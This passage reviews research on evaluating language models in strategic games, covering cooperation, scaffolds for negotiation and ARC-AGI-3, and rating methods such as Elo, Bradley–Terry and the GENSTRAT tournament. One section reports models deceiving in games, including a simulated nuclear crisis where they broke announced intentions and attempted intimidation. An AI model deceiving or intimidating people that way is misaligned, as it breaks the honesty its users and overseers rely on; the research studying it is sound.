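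Za and colleagues also found that some apparent inclinations may come from reasoning. Models cooperated more with copies of themselves, but just as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own. If the other player will probably do whatever you do, cooperating can look like the better choice even to a selfish player. The models' tendencies were still fairly stable, since forecasts based on a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios explained, on average, about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones.

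The effect of an instruction also depends on the game. *Coopshift* (2026) compares models' behaviour in the final round with their behaviour when more rounds would follow. The prospect of more rounds made them take better care of a shared resource but cooperate less in the traveller's dilemma, where two players do best together if both make high claims. It had little average effect on contributions to a public good. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the prompt's format affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better.

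### Changing the payoffs

A tester can also make defecting more or less profitable without changing the instructions. A model that starts to defect when the reward for defecting rises is responding to incentives. A model whose choices never change either ignores the payoffs or has a firm preference for one move.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the best strategy, so a good player should not change its behaviour. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that models often do. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models in the study cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Claude and Gemini showed the opposite pattern at larger scales. Testers therefore can't reliably infer a model's objective from the payoff sizes or the personality in the prompt, and the results are especially hard to interpret when both change at once.

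A good reputation has no value in a single-round game, so any cooperation there should come from inclination. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in such games, whether or not they reasoned first. Claude Opus 4.6, however, often cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, which offers the same temptation to defect. Claude may have been rewarding a partner who had cooperated in the nine earlier rounds. Differences in the prompts or models could also explain the conflict.

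A tester could also use the same position twice, first asking the model which move earns the most points and then, in a separate run, having it play from there. If the model identifies a profitable betrayal but doesn't carry it out, lack of ability probably doesn't explain the choice. If it can't identify the betrayal, the tester learns little about whether it is inclined to betray.

### Newer models and deception

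Current models will deceive when a game calls for it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf in which a secret evil team has to mislead everyone else. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes evil players carrying out coordinated schemes and inventing bluffs on the spot, though they had trouble with long-term plans. Because the game assigns these players a role that requires lying, the matches show the models' ability to deceive more clearly than their inclination to do so.

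*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which the models had more choice. Each model publicly announced its intentions and then chose its actions, which could differ from what it had announced. The models attempted deception and intimidation, even though they could have kept their word. An evaluator who sees a current model play honestly and lose therefore shouldn't assume that its training prevents it from lying in games.

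Recent Diplomacy results are much less detailed than those in the 2025 study. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists 15 models with scores between 31% and 60%, including Gemini 3 Pro at 60%, o3 at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. The page doesn't explain how the scores were calculated or give error margins, and it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model. Its scores can't show whether newer models still hold too often, write faulty orders or hesitate to betray an ally.

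## Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve, and do they carry over to new games?

Scaffolds often make up for something a model does badly, such as keeping track of offers or writing legal moves. If newer models do these things well on their own, scaffolding should help them less, and testing them with a minimal interface should come closer to testing the best system anyone can build. The ARC Prize Foundation expects this of scaffolding ideas that work on many kinds of tasks. But a scaffold can also supply something strong models still lack. For example, PokerSkill's expert rules cut the poker losses of GPT-5.5 and two Claude Opus models by about half or more.

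If a scaffold helps in one game but not in others, a high score with that scaffold is weak evidence of how well the system would play a game its designers had never seen.

### Two extra modules for negotiation

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tested 13 models with and without a scaffold on negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses. Two players exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each privately knows what every possible term is worth to it and what it would get without a deal.

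Good negotiators can make a deal more valuable for both sides. In one exercise, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm that can seek regulatory approval, which would make the invention far more profitable. The firm thinks approval is unlikely, while the inventor is optimistic. Suppose the firm puts the chance at 20% and the inventor at 70%. If they agree on a bonus of 100 due only on approval, the firm expects it to cost 20 on average, while the inventor expects to receive 70. If the inventor accepts this bonus in exchange for 45 less up front, each side expects to gain 25.

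Zhu and colleagues measure this with the joint surplus, which is how much the two players gain together compared with walking away. They divide it by the largest gain possible in that exercise:

((u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂)) / P*

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the deal is worth to each player, b₁ and b₂ are what each would get by walking away, and P* is the largest possible total. A score of 1 means the players found the best deal available to them as a pair.

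The scaffold adds two steps before each message. A state-tracking module first summarises the offers so far and estimates what the other side cares about, marking each estimate as stated or a hypothesis. A planning module then writes a goal for the round, some tactics and a possible offer. The opponent sees none of this. The planning prompt includes standard negotiation advice, such as making an ambitious opening offer and giving up terms that matter more to the other side than to you. The prompt contains nothing about any particular exercise, but it would probably still count as coaching under Kaggle's rules.

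The researchers measured joint surplus by having each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself 20 times in each condition. The players had to agree on salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. The table shows seven of the models. The fourth column gives the share of the gap between each model's score without the modules and 1 that it closed with them.

| Model | Bare | With both modules | Share of remaining room closed | Verified deals out of 20, bare and with modules |
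|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 25% | 19, 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | −11% | 20, 18 |
| Grok-4 | 0.943 | 0.941 | −4% | 18, 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 22% | 19, 18 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 74% | 19, 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 52% | 19, 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 43% | 20, 12 |

### How much the ceiling explains

Zhu and colleagues conclude that scaffolding helps weaker models a lot and has diminishing returns for the strongest. The raw gains fit this, but GPT-5 could have gained at most 0.040 because it already scored 0.960 without scaffolding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had six times as much room to improve.

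The four models with the highest bare scores closed an average of 8% of the gap between their bare score and the maximum, while the other nine closed 45%. If the ceiling fully explained the pattern, both groups would have closed about the same share. The ceiling therefore explains part of it, but the best negotiators also seem to have benefited less from the modules.

The figures for individual models are much less certain. GPT-5's gain of 0.010 has a 95% margin of error of 0.030, so the modules could have given it all the improvement it had left to make or made it noticeably worse. Flash's gain of 0.106 is larger and clearer, with a margin of 0.053.

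Models that are strong in general also do not always have high bare scores in this exercise. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the leading models of its time, but it started at 0.800 and gained about as much as Flash. The gains may depend more on whether a model already reasons at length before it replies. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, which do not, both improved significantly. The small reasoning models o4-mini and Grok-3 Mini had room to improve, but their gains were not statistically significant. The modules may partly replace reasoning that newer models do without being told to, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Testing this would require giving the bare models a similar amount of extra text to think in.

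### Better deals, but fewer of them

The averages in the table leave out failed negotiations. Flash reached a verified deal in only 12 of its 20 negotiations with the modules, so its average would be at most 0.60 if the other eight counted as zero.

Zhu and colleagues define the joint surplus of a failed negotiation as zero. With failures counted this way, the modules lower Flash's average joint surplus from 0.75 to 0.52 and Grok-3's from 0.81 to 0.72. Claude Opus 4.5's average rises from 0.76 to 0.90, and GPT-5's barely changes. The modules therefore led to better deals but a lower average result for Flash and Grok-3, two of the models with the largest published gains.

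Some of the failures may be reporting errors. A deal counts as verified only if both players report exactly the same terms and respect the exercise's limits, so two copies of Flash could agree on a good deal and then report it differently. The selection of models may also have favoured the bare condition, because most of them had to pass a screening test that included six successful bare negotiations of the same job offer.

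The modules also made some models worse at arithmetic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 negotiated against other models, it calculated the value of its own deals correctly 80.0% of the time without the modules and 56.8% with them. GPT-5.2 was always correct. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra notes and plans overload weaker models during the arithmetic.

### Which module helped

The state-tracking module alone significantly improved three of the 12 models tested with it, while the two modules together improved six. For Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.5, most of the gain appeared only with the planning module. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly with state tracking alone but not with both modules, so planning may have undone some of the benefit.

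Nobody tested the planning module alone. It could have helped because it made the models plan, because its advice was good, or because it used the tracker's notes. If the advice was the main reason it helped, strong models may have gained little because they already knew it.

### What happened to the rankings

Zhu and colleagues also had the models negotiate against one another, first all without the modules and then all with them. They ranked the models by the share of the surplus each one won, using an extended Bradley–Terry model that adjusts for who speaks first and which role each model plays. GPT-5 came first both times. Grok-3 rose from fifth to second and GPT-5.2 fell from third to ninth, although the error margins in the middle of the ranking overlap considerably.

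The gap between the first and last models' ratings grew slightly with scaffolding, whereas it should have shrunk if scaffolding mainly helped weaker models catch up. Based on the ratings, the top model would take about 64% of the surplus when playing the bottom one if neither had the modules, and about 66% if both did, with roles and speaking order balanced. Some weaker models did catch up in the exercises with several terms to trade, where ERNIE 4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh and Grok-3 Mini from eleventh to eighth. But o4-mini stayed last and fell further behind.

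These rankings cannot show how much the scaffold helps a model against a fixed opponent, because every opponent had it too.

### When models cannot use the extra structure

All of PieArena's models could negotiate competently on their own. A competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference included much smaller ones. In *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026), the organisers describe 944 agents that 76 teams entered in four games:

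- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields.
- A three-player prisoner's dilemma with repeated rounds and time to talk.
- Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick out their team's words.
- Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf.

One division allowed only open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other allowed any model. Four of the six top entries in the small-model division used models trained further on records of play. In the unrestricted division, five of the six relied on stronger models with prompts or other scaffolding.

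The exception was In2AI, a team that trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the three games other than Secret Mafia. The same model won the combined ranking for those games in both divisions. In the unrestricted division, it narrowly beat a GPT-5 agent that used prompts written for each game, by 38.0 to 37.1 on a rating scale where every agent starts at 25. Training a small model can therefore match a much stronger model with a scaffold, at least in games the small model has practised.

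Adding memory to an untrained small model could make it worse. The team RLGaming built its Secret Mafia player from Qwen3-8B in stages and measured the win rate after each one:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 21.7% |
| Better prompt | 25.0% |
| Memory and deductions about each player added | 16.7% |
| Training on a stronger model's games added | 45.0% |

All four percentages would fit 60 games per version. If the team played that many, the drop after adding memory could easily be luck, but the rise after training is unlikely to be. Another team, Tungsten, also found that its Qwen3-8B agent played worse with a memory that carried over between turns, which makes the drop more believable. RLGaming's figures do not include a trained model without the memory, so training alone may explain the rise.

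*MINDGAMES* concludes that added memory or reasoning steps often make a model play worse unless it has been trained to use them. But both of these examples involve an 8-billion-parameter model, and other teams did well by adding structure to stronger models without training them. Phoebus split GPT-5 mini's job in Secret Mafia between two agents, one that estimated each player's role and one that chose what to say and do. Its win rate was 70.0%, compared with 15.0% with a minimal prompt and 31.6% with written strategy advice but no split. RLGaming's other Secret Mafia entry raised GPT-5 nano's win rate from 52% to 78% by organising what the model saw, tracking its beliefs and goals, and adding lessons from practice games.

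Nearly all of GPT-5 nano's improvement came from playing as a villager, with its win rate rising from 16% to 60%. As a mafia member, it won 88% to 96% of the time with every version, so it had little room to improve. Belief tracking probably also helped villagers more because ordinary villagers have to work out everyone's role from talk and votes, while mafia members know who their partners are.

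Together with PieArena's, these results suggest that scaffolds may help mid-strength models most, which are good enough to use a scaffold but don't yet do the same work without one. The evidence is indirect, though, because the teams used different scaffolds, opponents and numbers of games. PieArena's screening would also have removed many models too weak to benefit.

### Why the Codenames rankings mixed two skills

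A clue in Codenames is illegal if it gives away a hidden word directly, and in this competition one illegal clue ended the game at once. This happened in 339 of the 879 games in the final stage. The table shows the results for the three best small-model entries:

| Team | Games | Ended by its own error | Ended by an opponent's error | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 69 | 4 | 34 | 31 |
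| STARS | 69 | 17 | 24 | 28 |
| RLGaming | 69 | 6 | 36 | 27 |

An agent could win many of these games by giving only legal clues, even if they were no better than its opponents' clues. A high rank therefore reflects both strategy and following the rules, and a scaffold that checks clues could raise a model's rank without improving its strategy. STARS had its model write code to screen possible clues, but it still ended a quarter of its games by giving an illegal clue.

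The problem was even bigger in Secret Mafia. RLGaming's winning small model made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them, and 61 games ended early because of an error. *MINDGAMES* treats the Secret Mafia rankings mainly as a measure of how well agents survived other players' mistakes. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the software replaced any invalid move with cooperation.

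As a rule of thumb, the organisers suggest treating a ranking as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length. They have also released a fixed set of strong opponents that rarely make errors, with a schedule of 198 games for testing new agents. Researchers could use this set to compare old and new models, with and without scaffolding, against the same opponents.

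### Evidence from newer models

PieArena and most of the MindGames agents use models from 2025 or earlier. Most evidence on newer models comes from tests without an opponent, so it concerns general reasoning and acting, not strategic capability.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models in a simple loop of thinking and acting, a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles, and one that wrote a full plan before acting. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold for the three Claude models, from weakest to strongest:

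| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions, where Opus already scored 83% with the simple loop. Opus gained the most on the harder ones, going from 56% with the simple loop to 84% with the three-role scaffold. The table leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those count as wrong answers, Opus's gain on the harder questions is 14 points, less than Haiku's 20.

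The study could exaggerate the benefit of structure because the simple loop had different web and editing tools and Starace switched off reasoning for every model. With reasoning off, the structured scaffolds may have supplied planning that Opus would normally do itself. The gap on the harder questions also varied by company, and was only 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On the single-player games of ARC-AGI-3, scaffolds have continued to produce large gains with newer models. In OpenAI's tests, retained reasoning and compaction closed 29% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's baseline score and a perfect score. In ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, the same two features closed nearly all of the gap. The two sets of tests used different games and somewhat different baselines, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that stronger models benefit less.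 Retained reasoning may even help stronger models more, because the reasoning they keep is better.

In another example, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% when ARC Prize tested it in July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). NVIDIA later reached 100% with the same model inside its AVO agent system, which manages the model's context, tools, memory and recovery from failures.

Whether gains shrink therefore depends on what the scaffold adds. Instructions to plan and keep track of things seem to lose value once a model does both without being told. Specialist knowledge, such as PokerSkill's rules, and memory that a model cannot provide for itself have remained valuable.

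### From one game to another

ARC Prize argued for testing models without scaffolds partly because scaffolds may not carry over to new games. Its evidence includes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold hand-built by researchers at Duke University. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the scaffold raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, TR87, but that the model scored 0.0% on another game, BP35, with or without it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar, and concludes that custom strategies do not transfer to games their designers have not seen.

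The same scaffold made a very large difference to the score in one game and none in BP35. But two games are too few to show that unfamiliarity was the reason, because BP35 may be harder for the model. The scoring could also hide some progress, since a model gets no credit for a level it doesn't finish. A better test would fix the scaffold in advance and then try it on many new games of varying difficulty.

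PieArena provides some evidence from strategic games because it used the same two modules in every exercise. When every model had the modules, ERNIE 4.5 rose five places in the exercises with several terms to trade. In an exercise where the players haggled over a single price, ERNIE 4.5 was last with or without the modules, and GPT-4.1 fell from fourth to tenth with them. The planning prompt emphasizes trading one term for another, which does not help when price is the only term. These changes in rank show that the modules' relative benefit depended on the kind of negotiation, but they do not prove that the modules hurt any model's haggling, because every model had them.

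Training can also fail to carry over. RLGaming's agents learned to counter particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and tended to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In2AI tried to avoid such narrow habits by training against several outside models with different styles of play. STARS used a more general scaffold, which contained no built-in strategies and had the model write its own code for each game. It came second among the small-model entries in the combined ranking without any training, and the team reported that win rates improved by an average of 15% across the games.

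### General scaffolds and game-specific ones

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested transfer more directly by running one unchanged agent, built on OpenAI's Codex, in three settings without opponents: two single-player games (ARC-AGI-3 and a set of mazes) and a collection of command-line tasks.

Rodionov changed one instruction to the agent. Instead of working until it had finished, the agent was to stop and report whenever it was unsure, and a simple program would then tell it to carry on. The program gave no advice about the task, but average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Maze scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, while command-line results barely changed. Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and did not use the maze results to choose it, so the maze improvement is evidence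 of transfer. The new version also used more computation, which may account for some of the gain.

Even with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, a scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 did better there than the general agent. The scaffold organised the agent's records by level and attempt, required a written description of how the game worked, and restarted the game automatically after a loss, but it supplied no extra rules or solutions. Adding only the automatic restart to the general agent closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. The general agent already had instructions on when to restart but did not always use them well.

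Rodionov also gave the agent seven practice mazes before a harder one. Practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at the lower of its two reasoning settings and had mixed results at the higher one. This resembles the memory result in MindGames, where a weaker model could not make good use of extra material.

Another way to make a scaffold general is to have the model work out each game's rules and write them as a program. *Schema* (2026) does this on ARC-AGI-3 and checks each revision of the program against the full record of what the model has seen so far. In one game, a revision improved predictions on the current level but cut agreement with the full record from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check in place, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the record.

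AutoHarness does something similar for games with opponents. Its procedure for writing a chess move checker also works for other games, though the checker itself does not. The procedure requires practice on the game engine beforehand. In TextCraft, too, a strategy handbook helped Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 5 only when the handbook drew on records of practice games. Evaluators testing a scaffolded system on new games therefore have to decide how much practice to allow beforehand.

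## Does winning against other models show a general strategic ability?

A model that wins most of its games against other models may be good at strategy in general, or it may have had weak opponents, drawn lucky cards, or learned that particular game from its training data. Evaluators can correct for much of this with better rating methods and fairer match schedules, and they can test models on games that nobody has played before.

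### How ratings work

A rating system turns match results into one number for each player. Under the Elo system, which chess players use, the expected score of player A against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the players' ratings and a draw counts as half a win. Players with equal ratings each expect to score 50%. A player who is 200 points ahead expects about 76%, and one who is 400 points ahead expects about 91%. Only the difference matters, so ratings from two separate competitions aren't comparable unless some players took part in both.

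Elo adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so the final numbers depend partly on the order of the games. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the results at once. It gives each player *i* a strength θᵢ, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This is the same curve on a different scale, where 200 Elo points equal about 1.15 units.

Both methods treat strength as a single quantity, which can lead to badly wrong predictions. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Each player wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating, and the ratings predict 50% for every match instead of 70–30. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) says Elo has "no predictive power" in games like rock-paper-scissors. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age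 of Empires II as examples of popular video games where such cycles occur.

### Who is in the opponent pool

When results form a cycle, a new entrant can change the ranking even though the other models play as before. If an exact copy of C joins the example above, B has two opponents it usually beats and A has two it usually loses to, so B wins 57% of its games and A wins 43%. This could easily happen on a real leaderboard, because companies often release several similar versions of a model. Zhu and colleagues removed near-identical versions when they chose the 13 models for PieArena.

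*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced Nash averaging, a rating method whose results don't change when a copy of a player is added. The method uses a hypothetical game in which two people each pick a player to represent them. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture of players, and each player's rating is its average result against that mixture. In the example, the mixture gives A, B and C a third each. If a copy of C enters, the copy and the original share C's third, and the ratings stay the same. Nash averaging applies to two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) introduced a method that is also unaffected by copies in games with more players or partly shared interests.

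This protection has drawbacks. If one model beats all the others, the equilibrium mixture contains only that model, so every other model's rating depends only on its results against that one opponent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that Nash averaging across tasks may similarly judge agents on only a few tasks, even when there is plenty of data, and that it gives testers no way to give important tasks more weight.

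Even without cycles, a win rate means little unless you know who the opponents were. In the unrestricted division of the Colonel Blotto contest in *MINDGAMES*, In2AI's entry won 96.8% of its 31 games and RLGaming's won 77.8% of its 162. RLGaming still ranked first, by 46.0 to 44.5, because the competition used the rating system TrueSkill, which accounts for opponents' strength and the amount of evidence. In2AI's rating had an uncertainty of 2.2 points, more than the gap between the two entries, so their order could easily be wrong.

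Some testers avoid the problem by giving every model the same opponents. Duffy and colleagues, for example, used Devstral-Small as the opponent in Diplomacy. Scores against a fixed opponent stay comparable for years, but a model may score well by using a trick that works only on that opponent, and once several models nearly always win, the test no longer separates them. A round-robin, in which every model plays every other, gets harder as models improve, but each model's rating depends on which others entered.

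### Seats and luck

The second player has a small advantage in Kuhn poker, and a good hand can matter far more than good play. Testers can remove much of both effects with paired deals, in which two models play the same deal twice and swap seats in between. Suppose the first seat gets a King and the second a Jack. Model X wins 2 chips with the King, and then model Y wins 1 chip with it. Each model had the King once, so X's lead of 1 chip comes from how they played.

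In a negotiation, the roles can be so unequal that swapping them is not enough for accurate predictions. The outcome is also a share of the surplus, and an ordinary rating would treat taking 51% of it and taking 95% of it as the same win. Zhu and colleagues therefore extended the Bradley–Terry model to predict the share *y* that player *i* takes from player *j*:

y ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), with μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) and η = θᵢ − θⱼ + γx + φ

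The Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Its mean μ is the expected share, and κ sets how closely results cluster around that mean in a given exercise. The skills are θᵢ and θⱼ, and *x* is +1 if player *i* speaks first and −1 if not, so γ measures the effect of speaking first. The last term, φ, is the advantage of player *i*'s role in that exercise.

For models without the extra modules, γ was −0.109, which means that if two negotiators were equally skilled, the one who spoke first would take about 47% of the surplus. Roles mattered more than speaking order. When a homeowner and a contractor negotiated the price of a job, the better role alone gave a negotiator about 62% of the surplus, almost as big an advantage as the strongest model's skill gave it over the weakest.

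The model's predictions of the share were off by 13.8 percentage points on average, compared with 16.9 for Elo and 16.5 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Most of the improvement came from correcting for role and speaking order. Without those corrections, the average error was 15.9 points, slightly worse than the 15.6 that the researchers got by rescaling Bradley–Terry ratings to predict shares.

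A single negotiation rating can hide how much a model's performance varies between exercises. Without the modules, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in the job-offer exercise and second in the licensing exercise, but eleventh of 13 in haggling over a price. Gemini 3 Pro ranked second with job offers and tenth with licences. The ratings are also a poor measure of how reliably a model reaches a deal, because a failed negotiation creates no surplus to divide. Deal rates ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE 4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

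Games with strict rules raise a similar problem when a model loses by making illegal moves. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses about 38,000 TextArena matches to estimate separately how well each model avoids ending a game early, through timeouts or repeated invalid moves, and how well it does in games that finish properly.

### Credit in team games

In Werewolf, a villager can identify the werewolf and still lose because the other villagers vote for someone else. The roles also have very different chances of winning, as GPT-5 nano's results in Secret Mafia showed.

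Suppose every player wins 90% of the time as mafia and 20% as a villager. A player who is mafia in half its games wins 55% overall, while an equally good player who is mafia in a third of its games wins 43%. Random role assignment evens out this difference only over many games. Google DeepMind reports that Elo and the similar system OpenSkill often fail to separate a model's skill from the luck of its roles.

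Game Arena therefore uses an equilibrium rating for Werewolf, in which zero means breaking even. DeepMind calculated it from 31,472 games and split each model's rating into contributions from the roles it played, which can show weaknesses that a single team win rate would hide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for example, had negative contributions as the Seer, a villager who can secretly learn other players' roles. DeepMind suggests that they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion.

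*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way to calculate this kind of rating, which treats the choice of model as a move in a larger game. The method finds an equilibrium of that game and rates each model by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it. A game with more than two players can have many equilibria with different ratings, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Redundant entries can still change the ratings under existing rules, so the paper proposes new rules designed to prevent this.

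A simpler approach is to have one model play all the villagers and another play all the werewolves. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) does this for nine-player Werewolf and reports a grid of villager win rates for every pair of models. This makes it clear which model was responsible for each result, but it does not measure how well a model works with unfamiliar teammates.

### How GENSTRAT generates its games

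None of these corrections deals with contamination, the presence of a test's content or solutions in a model's training data. A model could earn a high poker rating fairly because its training data included a great deal about poker. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating new games as needed.

The games are two-player zero-sum card games with hidden information, a family that includes Kuhn poker. A program chooses the deck, the hand sizes and a sequence of phases, which may include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at the opponent's cards. It also adds rules that apply only in some situations, then assembles a rulebook from text written for each part. The saved settings and a single number, the seed, are enough to recreate a game.

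In game 4643, for instance, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and starts with 10 chips, 3 of which go into the pot. Between betting rounds, players can peek at one of their opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of losing a chip. Later, if Alice holds a King, each player may swap a random card with the other. Each King subtracts 3 points from its holder's score at the end, so a player may want to give one away.

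The program uses random play to filter out badly designed games. It rejects a game if one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals, if players average more than ten moves each, or if some rules almost never apply. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 seeds. The researchers then picked 50 games that differed as much as possible, each time adding the one least like those already chosen.

They describe each game on five axes, which they measure by simulating simple players instead of language models:

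- **State space:** the number of different situations that players reach in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Temporal contingency:** how much the best action depends on later play and unseen cards.
- **Opponent dependence:** how much the comparison between actions changes with the opponent.
- **Information:** how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when planning.
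- **Precision:** how much a player loses by choosing an action close to the best one.

Temporal contingency turned out to matter most. To calculate it, the researchers try every action at a decision under many combinations of hidden cards, opponents and later choices. The payoffs vary for three reasons. Some actions are better on average (V_a), some circumstances are lucky whatever the player does (V_c), and some circumstances change which action is better (V_ac). The score is the average over decisions of

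V_ac / (V_a + V_c + V_ac)

The axis's name can mislead because a game with nothing to plan can get the maximum score of 1. For example, if a player has to guess a hidden coin flip, the game scores 1 because neither guess is better on average and neither side of the coin is luckier. Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge that the axis does not separate planning from hidden cards.

### The tournament

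Nine models played a round-robin in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September, each playing three to five opponents. Every model received the rulebook, what it had seen so far and a list of legal actions. This interface is close to minimal, although Kaggle tells its designers to leave out the help of a legal-action list. The tournament had 40,412 matches, or 20,206 paired deals.

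The researchers rated the models by chips because they had instructed them to win as many as possible. For a match between models *i* and *j*, they fitted

y = αᵢ − αⱼ + ε

where *y* is the chips *i* gained minus the chips *j* gained, α is a model's strength and ε is luck. A player who wins 3 chips has a margin of 6, because the opponent loses 3. The strengths add up to zero.

| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval |
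|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
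| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The gaps between the top, middle and bottom groups are clear, but the order of the first four models is not. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 played 260 paired deals against each other, and the average margin was only 0.02 chips.

Cycles don't seem to be a serious problem here. The higher-ranked model came out ahead in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, and luck could explain each of the six exceptions.

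The ratings depend on which models are in the pool. GPT-5.4's rating was +0.86 among the nine original models, +0.64 among all twelve, and +0.41 with Llama left out. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 0.19 and 0.23 throughout, so the gaps between models are more reliable than the individual ratings.

The scoring rule has a larger effect on the ranking. When the researchers counted wins instead of chips, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. Counting wins favours models that often win small pots. A model could therefore win more games than another model but fewer chips, so neither ranking is the single correct one.

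### How much the ranking depends on the game

Shadarevian and colleagues also estimated each model's strength on every game. The model-by-game interaction is how much models do better or worse on particular games than their averages predict. After they subtracted the effect of luck, this interaction was about a third as large as the variation between the models' averages. Without Llama, which is far weaker than the rest, the ratio was 0.65, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 1.31.

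So a ranking of similar models from a single game is unreliable. The formula for the reliability of a ranking across several scaffolds also applies to games. Without Llama, the variance between models is 0.19 and the variance of the interaction is 0.13, so a ranking from one game would have a reliability of 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.13) = 0.59, however many matches the models played. With 50 games, it would be 0.99.

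The models differed most on complex games. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 chips on the eight hardest. The researchers defined "hardest" partly by which features separated the models, but the gap was similar, at 5.2 chips, on the eight games with the most temporal contingency, which they selected without using any results. Larger stakes explain part of the increase. With payoffs on a common scale, the gap on the eight hardest games was 1.35 times the overall gap, compared with 1.7 times in chips.

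GPT-6 Astra was average on the easiest third of the games, at −0.03, but clearly strong on the hardest third, at +1.29. One of the easier games shows how a model can reason well and still lose chips against a particular opponent. The game has three cards, and a player with the Queen sometimes has to decide whether to call a bet. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked out that, at equilibrium, the opponent bluffs with the Jack 9 times out of 13. Astra then bluffed against Llama and lost six chips per bluff, because Llama called every time it had the Queen. GPT-5.4 folded the Queen, which happened to be right because the other models almost never bluffed.

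### Play against the equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, so they could compare models with equilibrium play as well as with one another. Ten models played 1,080 matches against the solutions. The five leading models nearly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

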